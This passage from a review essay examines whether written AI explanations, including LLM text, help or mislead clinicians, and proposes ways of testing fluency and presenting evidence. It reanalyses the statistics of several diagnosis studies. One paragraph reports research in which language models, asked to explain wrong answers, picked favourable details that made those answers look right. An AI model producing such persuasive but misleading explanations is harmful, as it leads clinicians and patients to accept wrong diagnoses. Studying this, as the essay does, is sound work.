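Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and their three diagnoses included the right one 16.1% of the time. With the AI, these figures rose to about 33% and 60%. A physician who always put the AI's diagnosis first would have been right about 79% of the time, so the physicians didn't just copy it. They probably often kept their own first choice and added the AI's suggestion below it, since the right diagnosis appeared in second or third place about 27% of the time with the AI, up from about 5% without it.

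| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | First diagnosis | Any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Saliency map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

In the MIT news report *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe says clinicians performed best with only a prediction. That matches the estimates for the first diagnosis, but the saliency map had the highest estimate when any of the three diagnoses counted. For the first diagnosis, the 8.1-point difference between text and prediction alone could be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.268 in the preprint's main text and 0.205 in a table, and the uncertainty range runs from text being about 21 points worse to about 4 points better.

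Text did better on one measure, the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, which was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were cautious about the language model's text and therefore thought harder. This is possible, but only about 38 physicians saw text in either order, and a correlation can be high even if everyone is overconfident. If three doctors are right about 20%, 30% and 40% of cases and report confidence of 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is perfect, though each is 50 percentage points too confident.

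### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

The physicians' accuracy did not fall with any display when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are "resilient", and Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a firewall, but the experiment was a weak test of whether expertise protects physicians from AI errors.

One problem with comparing the two groups is that the physicians' accuracy started at only 11.5%, so it could not fall far. Wrong advice with text lowered lay people's accuracy by 21.1 points from about 70%, a relative drop of roughly 30%. The same relative drop would have lowered the physicians' accuracy to about 8%.

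The experiment was too small to detect such a fall. About 19 physicians saw text after making their own diagnosis, and each received wrong advice on two or three photographs, for a total of about 48 decisions. If these photographs were as hard as the others, five or six of those decisions would have been right without help. Losing 30% of those would mean fewer than two extra mistakes. The comparison between text and prediction only is just as uncertain. With wrong advice, the estimated change in accuracy was 2.8 points better with text, but the range was from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better.

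Accuracy also misses many cases in which physicians follow wrong advice. Suppose a physician sees a photograph of a Lyme disease rash and first diagnoses cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection. The AI wrongly suggests pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash, and the text persuades her to change her answer. Both answers are wrong, so her accuracy hasn't changed, but she has followed wrong advice and may now leave an infection untreated. This could have happened often, because the physicians' first diagnosis was usually wrong. A better measure would be how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, but the preprint reports only changes in accuracy.

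The physicians may also have been reluctant to follow the AI in general, which is different from recognising its errors. When the advice was right, their accuracy rose by an estimated 10 points less with a text explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.105).

A stronger test would use a task that physicians often get right on their own, and would give them wrong advice more often. In the Siena experiment with heart tracings, for example, 30% of the advice was wrong.

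### Medical students and the "deferential" label

Xu and colleagues compared the physicians with medical students, who did the same task, because the lay people had a different one. They called participants deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points higher among participants who knew less about skin disease than among those who knew more (p = 0.005).

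These differences fit the idea that expertise protects people, but a participant can be labelled deferential without following the AI at all. Participants get this label if they are wrong on the two photographs with wrong advice and right on any of the others. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has about a 78% chance of getting both of those photographs wrong. Students would probably be labelled deferential more often simply because they know less.

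The same problem affects the finding that deferential people performed worse without help, which among lay people was a difference of 65.8% accuracy against 72.5% for the others. The definition of deference would produce some of this difference by itself, because less accurate people are more likely to get both wrong-advice photographs wrong even if they ignore the AI. Someone who is right half the time has a 25% chance of doing so, while someone who is right 90% of the time has a 1% chance. Zewe reports the difference as a sign that the people who most need help are the most easily misled, which may still be true.

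In the preprint, the deferential share did not fall steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI also says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, the share was 16.4 points lower among those with 10 to 20 years, but only 4.0 points lower among those with five to ten years and 3.1 points lower among those with more than 20. Neither of the two smaller differences was significant. Participants who did better on a short reasoning test were also less likely to be deferential. The test included a question about how long 50 printers would take to print 50 pages if ten printers took ten seconds to print ten.

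### Clinicians who diagnose melanoma

Clinicians who already look for skin cancer are a more informative group, because they get more diagnoses right on their own and so have more correct answers that AI could lead them to change. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from nevi in dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. They first worked without AI, then with its diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation listed features such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and outlined where the system had detected them.

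This text was more closely connected to the prediction than GPT-4V's reasons were, because the features it listed were a step in the system's calculation, as MYCIN's rules had been. The system first predicted which features were present, then diagnosed melanoma if at least two of them indicated melanoma. The text still could not explain how the neural network had detected a feature.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | Diagnosis, text and marked regions |
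|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with all advice | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with wrong advice | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis clearly raised clinicians' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on nevi. The explanation added less than a point (p = 0.34). It led clinicians to agree with the system slightly more often overall (p = 0.009). Their agreement with wrong advice rose by an estimated 4.8 points, with a range from a fall of 1.2 to a rise of 10.9.

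Clinicians' reported trust and confidence also rose. Chanda and colleagues give average increases of 17.5% for trust and 12.3% for confidence, but the average trust rating rose only from about 6.7 to 7.0 and the average confidence rating from about 7.5 to 7.8, roughly 3.5% each. The larger figures probably come from averaging each rating's percentage change, which exaggerates increases from low scores. For example, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100%, but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only 50%.

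Practice may also explain some of the increase, because the clinicians rated the same images in the last two phases and always saw the explanations last. The final display showed how certain the system was, but clinicians trusted its uncertain predictions as much as its confident ones (6.96 and 6.95).

Clinicians with more dermoscopy experience tended to benefit more from the explanations, though the correlation was weak (0.2, p = 0.03). Those who rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. A list of dermoscopic features may help only readers who can check whether those features are present.

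A follow-up eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), had a more favourable result. 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a standard AI system. The gain was statistically significant, but it amounts to roughly one more correct diagnosis in every 36 images. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier one was too imprecise to rule out a gain of about two percentage points. Dermatologists in the 2025 study also looked at more places in the image when they disagreed with the system or when the lesion was complex, which suggests that these cases took more effort.

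Both studies combined text with marked regions, so we can't separate the effect of the text from that of the regions. This matters because, when the advice was wrong in the chest X-ray experiment, text with a saliency map did better than text alone.

### How much expertise protects

In all these groups, researchers compared wrong advice that came with text to wrong advice that came alone. The table shows how many percentage points more often people were wrong when they had text:

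| Readers | Extra errors with text | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people judging moles (Xu and colleagues) | 6.2 | −1.3 to 13.7 |
| Mostly trainees judging chest X-rays (Kayser and colleagues) | More than 6 | p between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Clinicians judging moles, text with marked regions (Chanda and colleagues) | 4.8 | −1.2 to 10.9 |
| Primary care physicians naming skin diseases (Xu and colleagues) | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.3 |

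None of these results is statistically significant on its own, but the first three are similar in size and point in the same direction. The physicians' estimate points the other way, though its range is wide enough to include an increase of five or six points. These results therefore give no good reason to think that text misleads lay people much more than it misleads clinicians, but they don't rule it out, because the tasks, images and texts all differed.

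The groups may differ more in how much they gain when the advice is right. Compared with the prediction alone, text added about five points for lay people and less than one for the X-ray readers, but subtracted an estimated 10 for the primary care physicians. The figures for lay people and primary care physicians are uncertain, but they suggest that clinicians may face a similar risk from text with less benefit.

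According to Xu, as reported by Zewe, clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while other people use it to form an opinion. Expertise could plausibly help in this way, but only if the clinician's initial diagnosis is good. Participants in Chanda and colleagues' study agreed with 63% of the wrong advice even without an explanation. Checking the advice against their own diagnosis would not have helped if they had already made the same mistake.

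### Seeing the AI's answer first

If having their own diagnosis in mind protects clinicians, it could matter whether they form one before they see the AI's. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first could anchor them, meaning that it influences their later judgement. A doctor who sees "melanoma" before examining a mole may notice its irregular border and pay less attention to signs that it is harmless.

Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between the human-first and AI-first orders. In the human-first order, lay people were 0.5 points more accurate (p = 0.650) and physicians were 2.0 points less accurate (p = 0.572). In the AI-first order, hiding the AI's help and asking people to reconsider also did not significantly change their accuracy. This suggests that removing the AI's help from the screen may not undo its influence, although the participants had received no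 new information to give them a reason to change their minds.

The evidence for anchoring comes from the share of participants labelled deferential. Among physicians who saw text, this share was 19.0 points higher in the AI-first order. With about 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of three or four people. After adjustment for characteristics such as age and experience, the difference shrank to 12.1 points and was not significant (p = 0.150). The evidence that text makes anchoring worse is mixed. The adjusted difference was almost zero for physicians who saw only a prediction, but among lay people it was slightly smaller with text (7.4 points) than with the other displays (almost 10).

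The preprint nevertheless calls its results "clear evidence" for the human-first order, and its abstract says seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. The published abstract, on Stanford University's *All Publications* page, says only that seeing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", which fits the data better. An experiment would need roughly 270 physicians in each order to have a good chance of detecting a 12-point difference, assuming about half of them were deferential.

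Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on the order of decisions, including *Rams, hounds and white boxes* by Cabitza and colleagues (2023), which examines ways for people and AI to work together on medical diagnoses. The results from Xu and colleagues are too weak to show that having the doctor decide first prevents errors. This order does record what the doctor thought before she saw the advice, so a hospital could find out how often the AI's advice leads doctors to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one. However, she has to decide twice, which may be reasonable for a suspicious mole but is harder to justify for every routine case in a busy clinic.

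## Whether fluency itself misleads

The chest X-ray and skin experiments give some evidence that written explanations lead people to accept more wrong advice. One possible cause is fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. Language models write smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so they would easily mislead a reader who mistakes smooth writing for sound reasoning. But those experiments compared text with a bare prediction or a picture, and adding text changes much more than ease of reading, so they can't isolate the effect of fluency.

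### The hypothesis and its rivals

The fluency hypothesis is about two explanations that contain the same facts, express the same certainty and support the same advice. It predicts that readers will believe the advice more when the text is easier to read, even if the advice is wrong. For wrong advice, researchers could measure this as:

fluency effect = share accepted with easier text − share accepted with harder text

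A positive result would support the hypothesis. The result could also be negative, because a doctor who understands the text quickly has more attention left for the X-ray.

Five other features of written explanations could cause the same mistakes:

| Rival cause | How it could make wrong advice convincing | What a fair test would change |
|---|---|---|
| More information | The text gives reasons that a bare prediction lacks | The number of facts |
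| Greater length | Readers take a long text as a sign of careful work | The number of words, with the same facts |
| Confident tone | "This is clearly pneumonia" sounds surer than "this may be pneumonia" | Only the words that express certainty |
| Human-like manner | Text that sounds like a colleague gets the trust a colleague would | The voice, or what readers believe about who wrote it |
| True clinical details with a wrong conclusion | The doctor finds the opacity the text mentions, and so accepts the pneumonia | Whether the details are true |

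If fluent writing misleads doctors, plainer explanations should help. But a plain list of the same details could mislead them just as much if the problem is that true details are attached to a wrong conclusion.

The features are hard to separate because changing one often changes another. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which asking language models for different persuasive styles substantially changed the length of their text. Limiting the length could make the text less persuasive.

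### Easier statements can seem truer

The psychological evidence for the hypothesis comes mostly from studies of single sentences. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether the colour of a sentence affects whether people believe it. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often.

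The colour of a sentence carries no information about geography, so this design isolates fluency very well. The effect was small, though, at about 0.13 standard deviations. One proposed explanation is that people learn to associate ease with truth, so they use ease as a clue when they don't know the answer.

Many other things affect how easily people take in information, including fonts, handwriting, sound quality and the familiarity of a speaker's accent (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021, *Metacognitive experiences as information*). The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* includes an experiment in which people judged rhyming sayings more accurate than sayings that didn't rhyme. Only five of the studies in the review were about health care.

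Later researchers have had trouble reproducing some of these effects. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments with statements in high or low colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast made reading easier, but they were no more likely to believe them. After combining their results with published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

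Wording is more relevant than colour to written explanations. In a 2010 experiment by Hansen and Wänke, people were more likely to believe trivia claims when they were worded concretely than when the same claims were worded abstractly. For example, "The Roe River flows into the Missouri River" is more concrete than "The Roe River is a tributary of the Missouri River". The standardised effect (the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people) was 0.48, but there were only 46 participants.

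In *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the experiment with about five times as many people, once on paper and once online. The effects were only 0.08 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero. Concrete wording is not quite the same as fluent wording, but these results are a reason not to assume that small changes in phrasing have large effects on belief.

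These experiments tested students and online volunteers on isolated facts that few of them would know. A doctor judging a diagnosis can examine the patient and draw on her training, so ease of reading may influence her less.

### Explanations that satisfy without explaining

Readers may overrate explanations partly because they are poor judges of their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out how the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

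A doctor could also think she understands an AI's explanation better than she does, and not notice until somebody asked her what would change the prediction. But the participants rated what they already knew about the devices, so the experiment doesn't show that smoother text makes the illusion stronger.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested written explanations on people without training, students on a neuroscience course and neuroscience experts. Participants read descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a poor one that mostly restated the finding. Some explanations also contained irrelevant information about the brain. This information made the poor explanations more satisfying to the untrained people and the students, but not to the experts.

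This suggests that expertise can protect readers in their own field. But the experts may have had an easier task than clinicians do, because they could see from the text alone that the brain information explained nothing. A doctor often has to compare an explanation with an X-ray to find out that it is wrong. The brain information also made the explanations longer and more technical, and probably no easier to read, so the experiment is better evidence about irrelevant information than about fluency.

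Even an empty explanation may increase trust. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested software that recommends food. Participants saw real explanations, explanations that conveyed no information, or none at all. The empty explanations produced about as much reported trust as the real ones. The study had only 30 participants across the three groups, and they were not experts, so it is weak evidence about clinicians. It does suggest that having an explanation can affect trust, whatever it says and however well it reads.

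### Longer text and greater confidence

The evidence from language models is strongest for length of explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. Each person saw 40 questions from school and professional exams or from trivia quizzes. The explanations came in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave no reasons, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

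People were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if length made a difference as if it didn't. There was even stronger evidence that a short explanation made people more confident in an answer than they were when it came with no reasons.

Long explanations made people more confident without making them clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often readers thought a randomly chosen right answer was more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Readers of long explanations did so about 54% of the time, and readers who saw no reasons did so about 57% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

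Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers used length as a shallow clue to accuracy. That is plausible, but the longer explanations also differed in content. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they have the same velocity afterwards. A long explanation gave the correct reason, that carts stuck together move together. A short one gave a different and false reason, that velocity "is conserved in collisions", when the conserved quantity is momentum.

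Tone also had a strong effect. People were most confident after "I am sure", less confident after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". A smoothly written explanation could therefore persuade readers just by sounding certain.

The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A clinician should do better in her own field. The models were also older, including GPT-3.5, and a newer model might write explanations that make errors easier to spot.

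In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues also compared explanations of different lengths. They gave 559 people ten logic problems with a model's answer alone, the answer with its full reasoning, or the answer with a summary of the reasoning. People who saw the summary did about as well as those who saw only the answer. The full reasoning appeared before the answer and the summary beside it, so comparing those two groups can't separate the effect of length from that of timing.

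### Persuasive wording without extra length

Marusich and colleagues came closer to separating style from length. They asked 320 members of the public to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about each person. A quarter of them saw no explanation, and the others saw one in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The three styles had similar average word counts and reading levels.

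Before collecting data, the researchers hypothesized that more persuasive text would make people follow the AI more often and lower their accuracy, but the results supported neither hypothesis. Only the neutral text clearly made people follow the AI more often than the AI's prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase was less certain with mildly persuasive text, and extreme persuasion seems to have added little. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44).

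These results count against the idea that a persuasive tone is the main cause of over-reliance, because having any explanation seems to have mattered more than its style. People took much longer to decide after reading the extreme version, and its exaggerated and manipulative language may have put them off. A moderately confident tone could still be more convincing than such language.

The experiment didn't test fluency directly either, because the researchers kept reading level roughly constant. It suggests that text can increase reliance without adding many facts, since participants could already see the facts about each person in the table. But the text also highlighted which facts supported the prediction, and it appeared word by word, like a chatbot's reply, either of which could have made the AI more convincing.

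Marusich and colleagues also looked separately at right and wrong predictions. With an explanation, people followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation. A trade-press article, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a similar result among people screening real entries to a social-impact competition. Adding a narrative explanation made them follow the AI more often without improving their decisions.

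Text that people find convincing doesn't always change their decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 93% of users found narratives about SHAP scores more convincing than the scores alone. The narratives also tended to improve users' tested understanding of the model, but they did not affect whether users agreed with it.

### Fewer errors caught in puzzles, more in logic questions

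*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *The Persuasion Paradox*) seems at first to be strong evidence that fluent text hides errors. University students attempted ten visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. The AI was right about six and wrong about four. When it was wrong, students who saw a written explanation chose the correct answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI gave to each option.

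Each group had only 20 students, so these figures represent 13 and 30 corrected errors out of 80. A test of all four AI displays together gave p = 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The revised paper treats the difference as descriptive.

The two groups also saw predictions from different AI systems, as well as different displays. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the written explanations and their predictions, while DCNet, a program trained on puzzles of this kind, produced the probabilities. Students in the two groups may have seen different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to correct than others. The probabilities were often spread over several options, so students could see that the AI was unsure. That visible uncertainty, rather than any harm done by the text, could explain some of the difference between the groups.

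Cohen and colleagues then tested questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, on 80 other students. This time the AI was ChatGPT-5, and the written explanations did best:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Clarity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | | | |
| AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 3.50 |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 4.42 |
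| **Logic questions** | | | |
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | – |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.40 |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.70 |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 3.74 |

In both tasks, students corrected more errors with the displays they rated clearer, the opposite of what we would expect if fluency made people accept wrong advice. In the puzzles, they rated the probabilities clearer than the text and corrected more errors with the probabilities. In the logic questions, they rated the AI's text clearest and corrected the most errors with it. However, rated clarity is only a rough measure of fluency, and the displays also differed in content.

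A likely reason for the contrast is that readers can check a written argument more easily against a written question than against a pattern of shapes. Reading an X-ray may be more like solving the puzzles, and reviewing a written case more like answering the logic questions. But the experiments also used different AI models for the two tasks, so the results can't show which difference mattered.

For the logic questions, the paper prints identical test statistics for the number of errors corrected and for overall accuracy, which suggests that one set was copied by mistake. Accuracy was clearly higher with the AI's explanation (72.5%) than with the prediction alone (48.5%), but it is less certain that the difference in corrected errors was statistically significant.

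### What the clinician studies can show

Studies of clinicians and medical students have found that explanations can make wrong advice more harmful, but none described so far varied fluency alone. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students each made 15 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Fluency could produce this pattern, but so could any of the five other possible causes.

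*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's recommendations, even when those recommendations were wrong. The explanations didn't come from a modern language model, so over-reliance doesn't require the smooth prose of current chatbots, although such prose could make it worse.

In the chest X-ray experiment, true details attached to a wrong conclusion may have misled readers, since they accepted the most false alarms when the text described the X-ray well. True details are probably not the whole explanation, because readers were also slow to reject text that radiologists had rated as poor. Fluency might explain some of the rest, but so might the difficulty of checking a sentence against an X-ray. A confident tone is a less likely cause, because many of the sentences contained hedges such as "may reflect".

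Language models can easily produce this mixture of true details and wrong conclusions. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers asked models to explain incorrect answers. The models often reframed the question or selected details that favoured the wrong answer, and their explanations made wrong answers look right to people and to other language models. The human raters often disagreed with one another, so it is hard to say how convincing the explanations were.

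The neonatal experiment comes closest to comparing how clinicians respond to smooth and clumsy text. Staff tended to choose better actions with summaries written by clinicians than with BT-45's more disjointed ones. But neither kind of summary gave advice, so the experiment couldn't test whether good writing makes wrong advice more convincing.

Making explanations deliberately difficult to read would be premature. Some researchers reported that people reasoned more accurately when a problem was in a hard-to-read font, perhaps because they had to slow down, but *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that this result has been hard to replicate.

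### An experiment that would test fluency

A direct test would give clinicians the same facts in polished, plain and list form, with both right and wrong advice. For a patient with suspected pneumonia, the texts could be:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Polished | A patchy opacity at the base of the right lung, a C-reactive protein of 140 mg/L and an oxygen saturation of 91% together suggest pneumonia. |
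| Plain | There is a patchy opacity. It is at the base of the right lung. C-reactive protein is 140 mg/L. Oxygen saturation is 91%. These findings suggest pneumonia. |
| List | Findings that suggest pneumonia: patchy opacity at the base of the right lung; C-reactive protein 140 mg/L; oxygen saturation 91%. |

All three versions give the same findings and use "suggest", so they express the same certainty. The polished and plain versions are also almost the same length, at 25 and 27 words. The list is a little shorter, so comparing the polished and plain versions is the cleaner test.

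The same written explanation could accompany correct advice for one patient and wrong advice for another. The first patient might have pneumonia, while the second has the same three findings, but the opacity is collapsed lung tissue and the C-reactive protein is high because of arthritis. Every detail in the explanation would be true for both patients, but the conclusion would be wrong for the second. Clinicians would have to find the difference in the X-ray and the medical history.

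Keeping the content constant would take care, because polishing can change a text's meaning, as the narration of the intensive care risk did. Even joining two findings with "but" implies that they point in different directions. Clinicians who aren't taking part should therefore check that each set of texts makes the same claims.

The researchers would also have to confirm that the polished text is easier to read, by measuring reading time and asking participants how easy they found each version. Doctors are used to short notes, so they might find the list easiest. If so, under the fluency hypothesis, the list should be the most convincing form.

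Each clinician would make a diagnosis before seeing the advice and another afterwards. Different clinicians would see the same patient with different forms of text, so that easier cases didn't favour one form. A group that saw only the prediction would show whether any of the texts was better than no text.

The results for right and wrong advice would have to stay separate. In this invented example, the AI is right for 70 patients out of 100, and polishing has one of two effects:

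| | Plain text | Polished text, if ease makes advice more believable | Polished text, if ease helps doctors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 69 | 71 | 74 |

Polishing increases the number of correct decisions in both cases, so it would look successful in a study that reported only overall accuracy, even if it also made wrong advice more convincing.

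The experiment would need about 1,560 decisions on wrong advice for each form of text to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 50% in the share of wrong advice accepted. Kayser and colleagues had 510 for each display. With three forms and an AI that is right 70% of the time, about 156 clinicians would each have to judge 100 patients. This calculation treats every decision as independent, and the real number would depend on how much clinicians and cases differ.

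## Ways of presenting text so that clinicians can check it

Designers can try to make wrong advice easier to catch without knowing whether fluency itself misleads. A survey by Fok and Weld, cited in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024), found that explanations rarely helped people and AI do better together than either did alone unless they helped people verify the answer. An ordinary paragraph of reasons leaves most of the verifying to doctors. Several other designs help them more, but few trials have tested these designs with clinicians, and even fewer have tested them with written explanations.

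### Linking each sentence to its source

In the simplest design, every claim links to the evidence for it in the patient's record. Clicking on "lactate of 3.6" opens the blood result with its date, and clicking on "opacity" outlines a region of the X-ray. This should expose claims that the record doesn't support. In the flawed narration of the 74-year-old woman's risk, for example, the sepsis, unlike the lactate, would have no result to link to.

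A link from a claim to its source can't show what the text leaves out, such as the patient's normal blood pressure. It also doesn't show that the model used that source, because software can find a genuine source for a claim after the model has produced its answer. The link helps only if the doctor opens it, and a doctor who never does might still find the links reassuring.

The trial evidence is limited. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) describes Deep-DxSearch, a system that retrieves medical evidence and shows it alongside its reasoning. Three physicians, with between six and more than ten years of experience, made diagnoses with and without AI and preferred Deep-DxSearch to another model, DeepSeek-R1. The paper also notes the time they needed to review the retrieved evidence. Three physicians are too few to establish much, and the comparison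 can't isolate the effect of the links to evidence because the two systems differed in other ways too.

The chest X-ray experiment combined text with saliency maps, but it doesn't fill this gap, because each map was for a whole prediction, not a particular sentence.

### Evidence for and against several diagnoses

A text with perfect links can still support only one diagnosis. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the system doesn't have to recommend anything. It narrows the options to a few likely ones, and the doctor chooses which to examine and sees the evidence for and against each.

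In Miller's example, the system narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support it, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it. This should expose a diagnosis that looks convincing only because no alternatives were mentioned. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better.

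Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate the evidence with a measure called weight of evidence:

weight = log [ P(finding | diagnosis) / P(finding | the other diagnoses) ]

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose C-reactive protein is raised in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of patients with alternative diagnoses. Its weight is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29, which is weak support. If signs of lost lung volume appear on the X-rays of 10% of patients with pneumonia and 40% of the others, their weight is about −1.39. A paragraph in favour of pneumonia could present the first finding as strong evidence and leave out the second.

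Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 members of the public, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The model was wrong about six of the houses. One group saw its prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence on all three price ranges without a prediction:

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on every option |
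|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence on every option were the best at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Their rates for right and wrong predictions differed by 22 percentage points, compared with 8 points for people who saw only a prediction and 5 for people who saw evidence only for the predicted option. Using the extra evidence didn't take significantly longer.

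But the benefit depends on the model's accuracy. Compared with showing the prediction, showing evidence on every option made people about 7 percentage points more likely to reject a right prediction and 21 points more likely to reject a wrong one. With a model that is right 90% of the time, this would lose about six right answers per 100 cases and avoid two wrong ones. Even if every avoided mistake became a right answer, the design would increase the number of right answers only with a model that is right less than about 76% of the time.

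The evidence can also be misleading. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and the evidence against a high price was strong. Every participant chose medium, but the price was high. Showing several options can't correct the model's errors when it is wrong about all of them.

A second experiment was less favourable. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. The evidence appeared as bar charts accompanied by text from GPT-4o, because people in a pretest had trouble understanding the charts alone. Participants in the evaluative AI group had to click buttons to see the evidence for and against.

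This group had the highest average error, 0.230 on a scale where always answering 50% would score 0.25. People with no AI scored 0.200, and those who saw only the model's estimate scored 0.173. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154), so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI did harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened all the evidence in every round. This may partly explain why the result differs from that of Le and colleagues, who showed the evidence without requiring a click. The two studies also used different tasks and numbers of questions. Miller had already written that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too.

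Neither experiment tested clinicians. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against several skin cancer diagnoses. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on time-critical medical decisions in which AI summarised the patient's information, either with or without recommending what to do. The summary alone didn't significantly improve diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.33), and adding recommendations made no significant further difference (p = 0.15). Miller intended evaluative AI for important decisions that are fairly rare and leave time to explore the options, so it may not suit emergencies.

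### Prompts to commit or reflect

The software can prompt a doctor to enter her own diagnosis, or one finding that doesn't fit that diagnosis, before it shows the AI's advice. This should expose disagreements with the AI that she would otherwise miss because its reasons seemed sensible.

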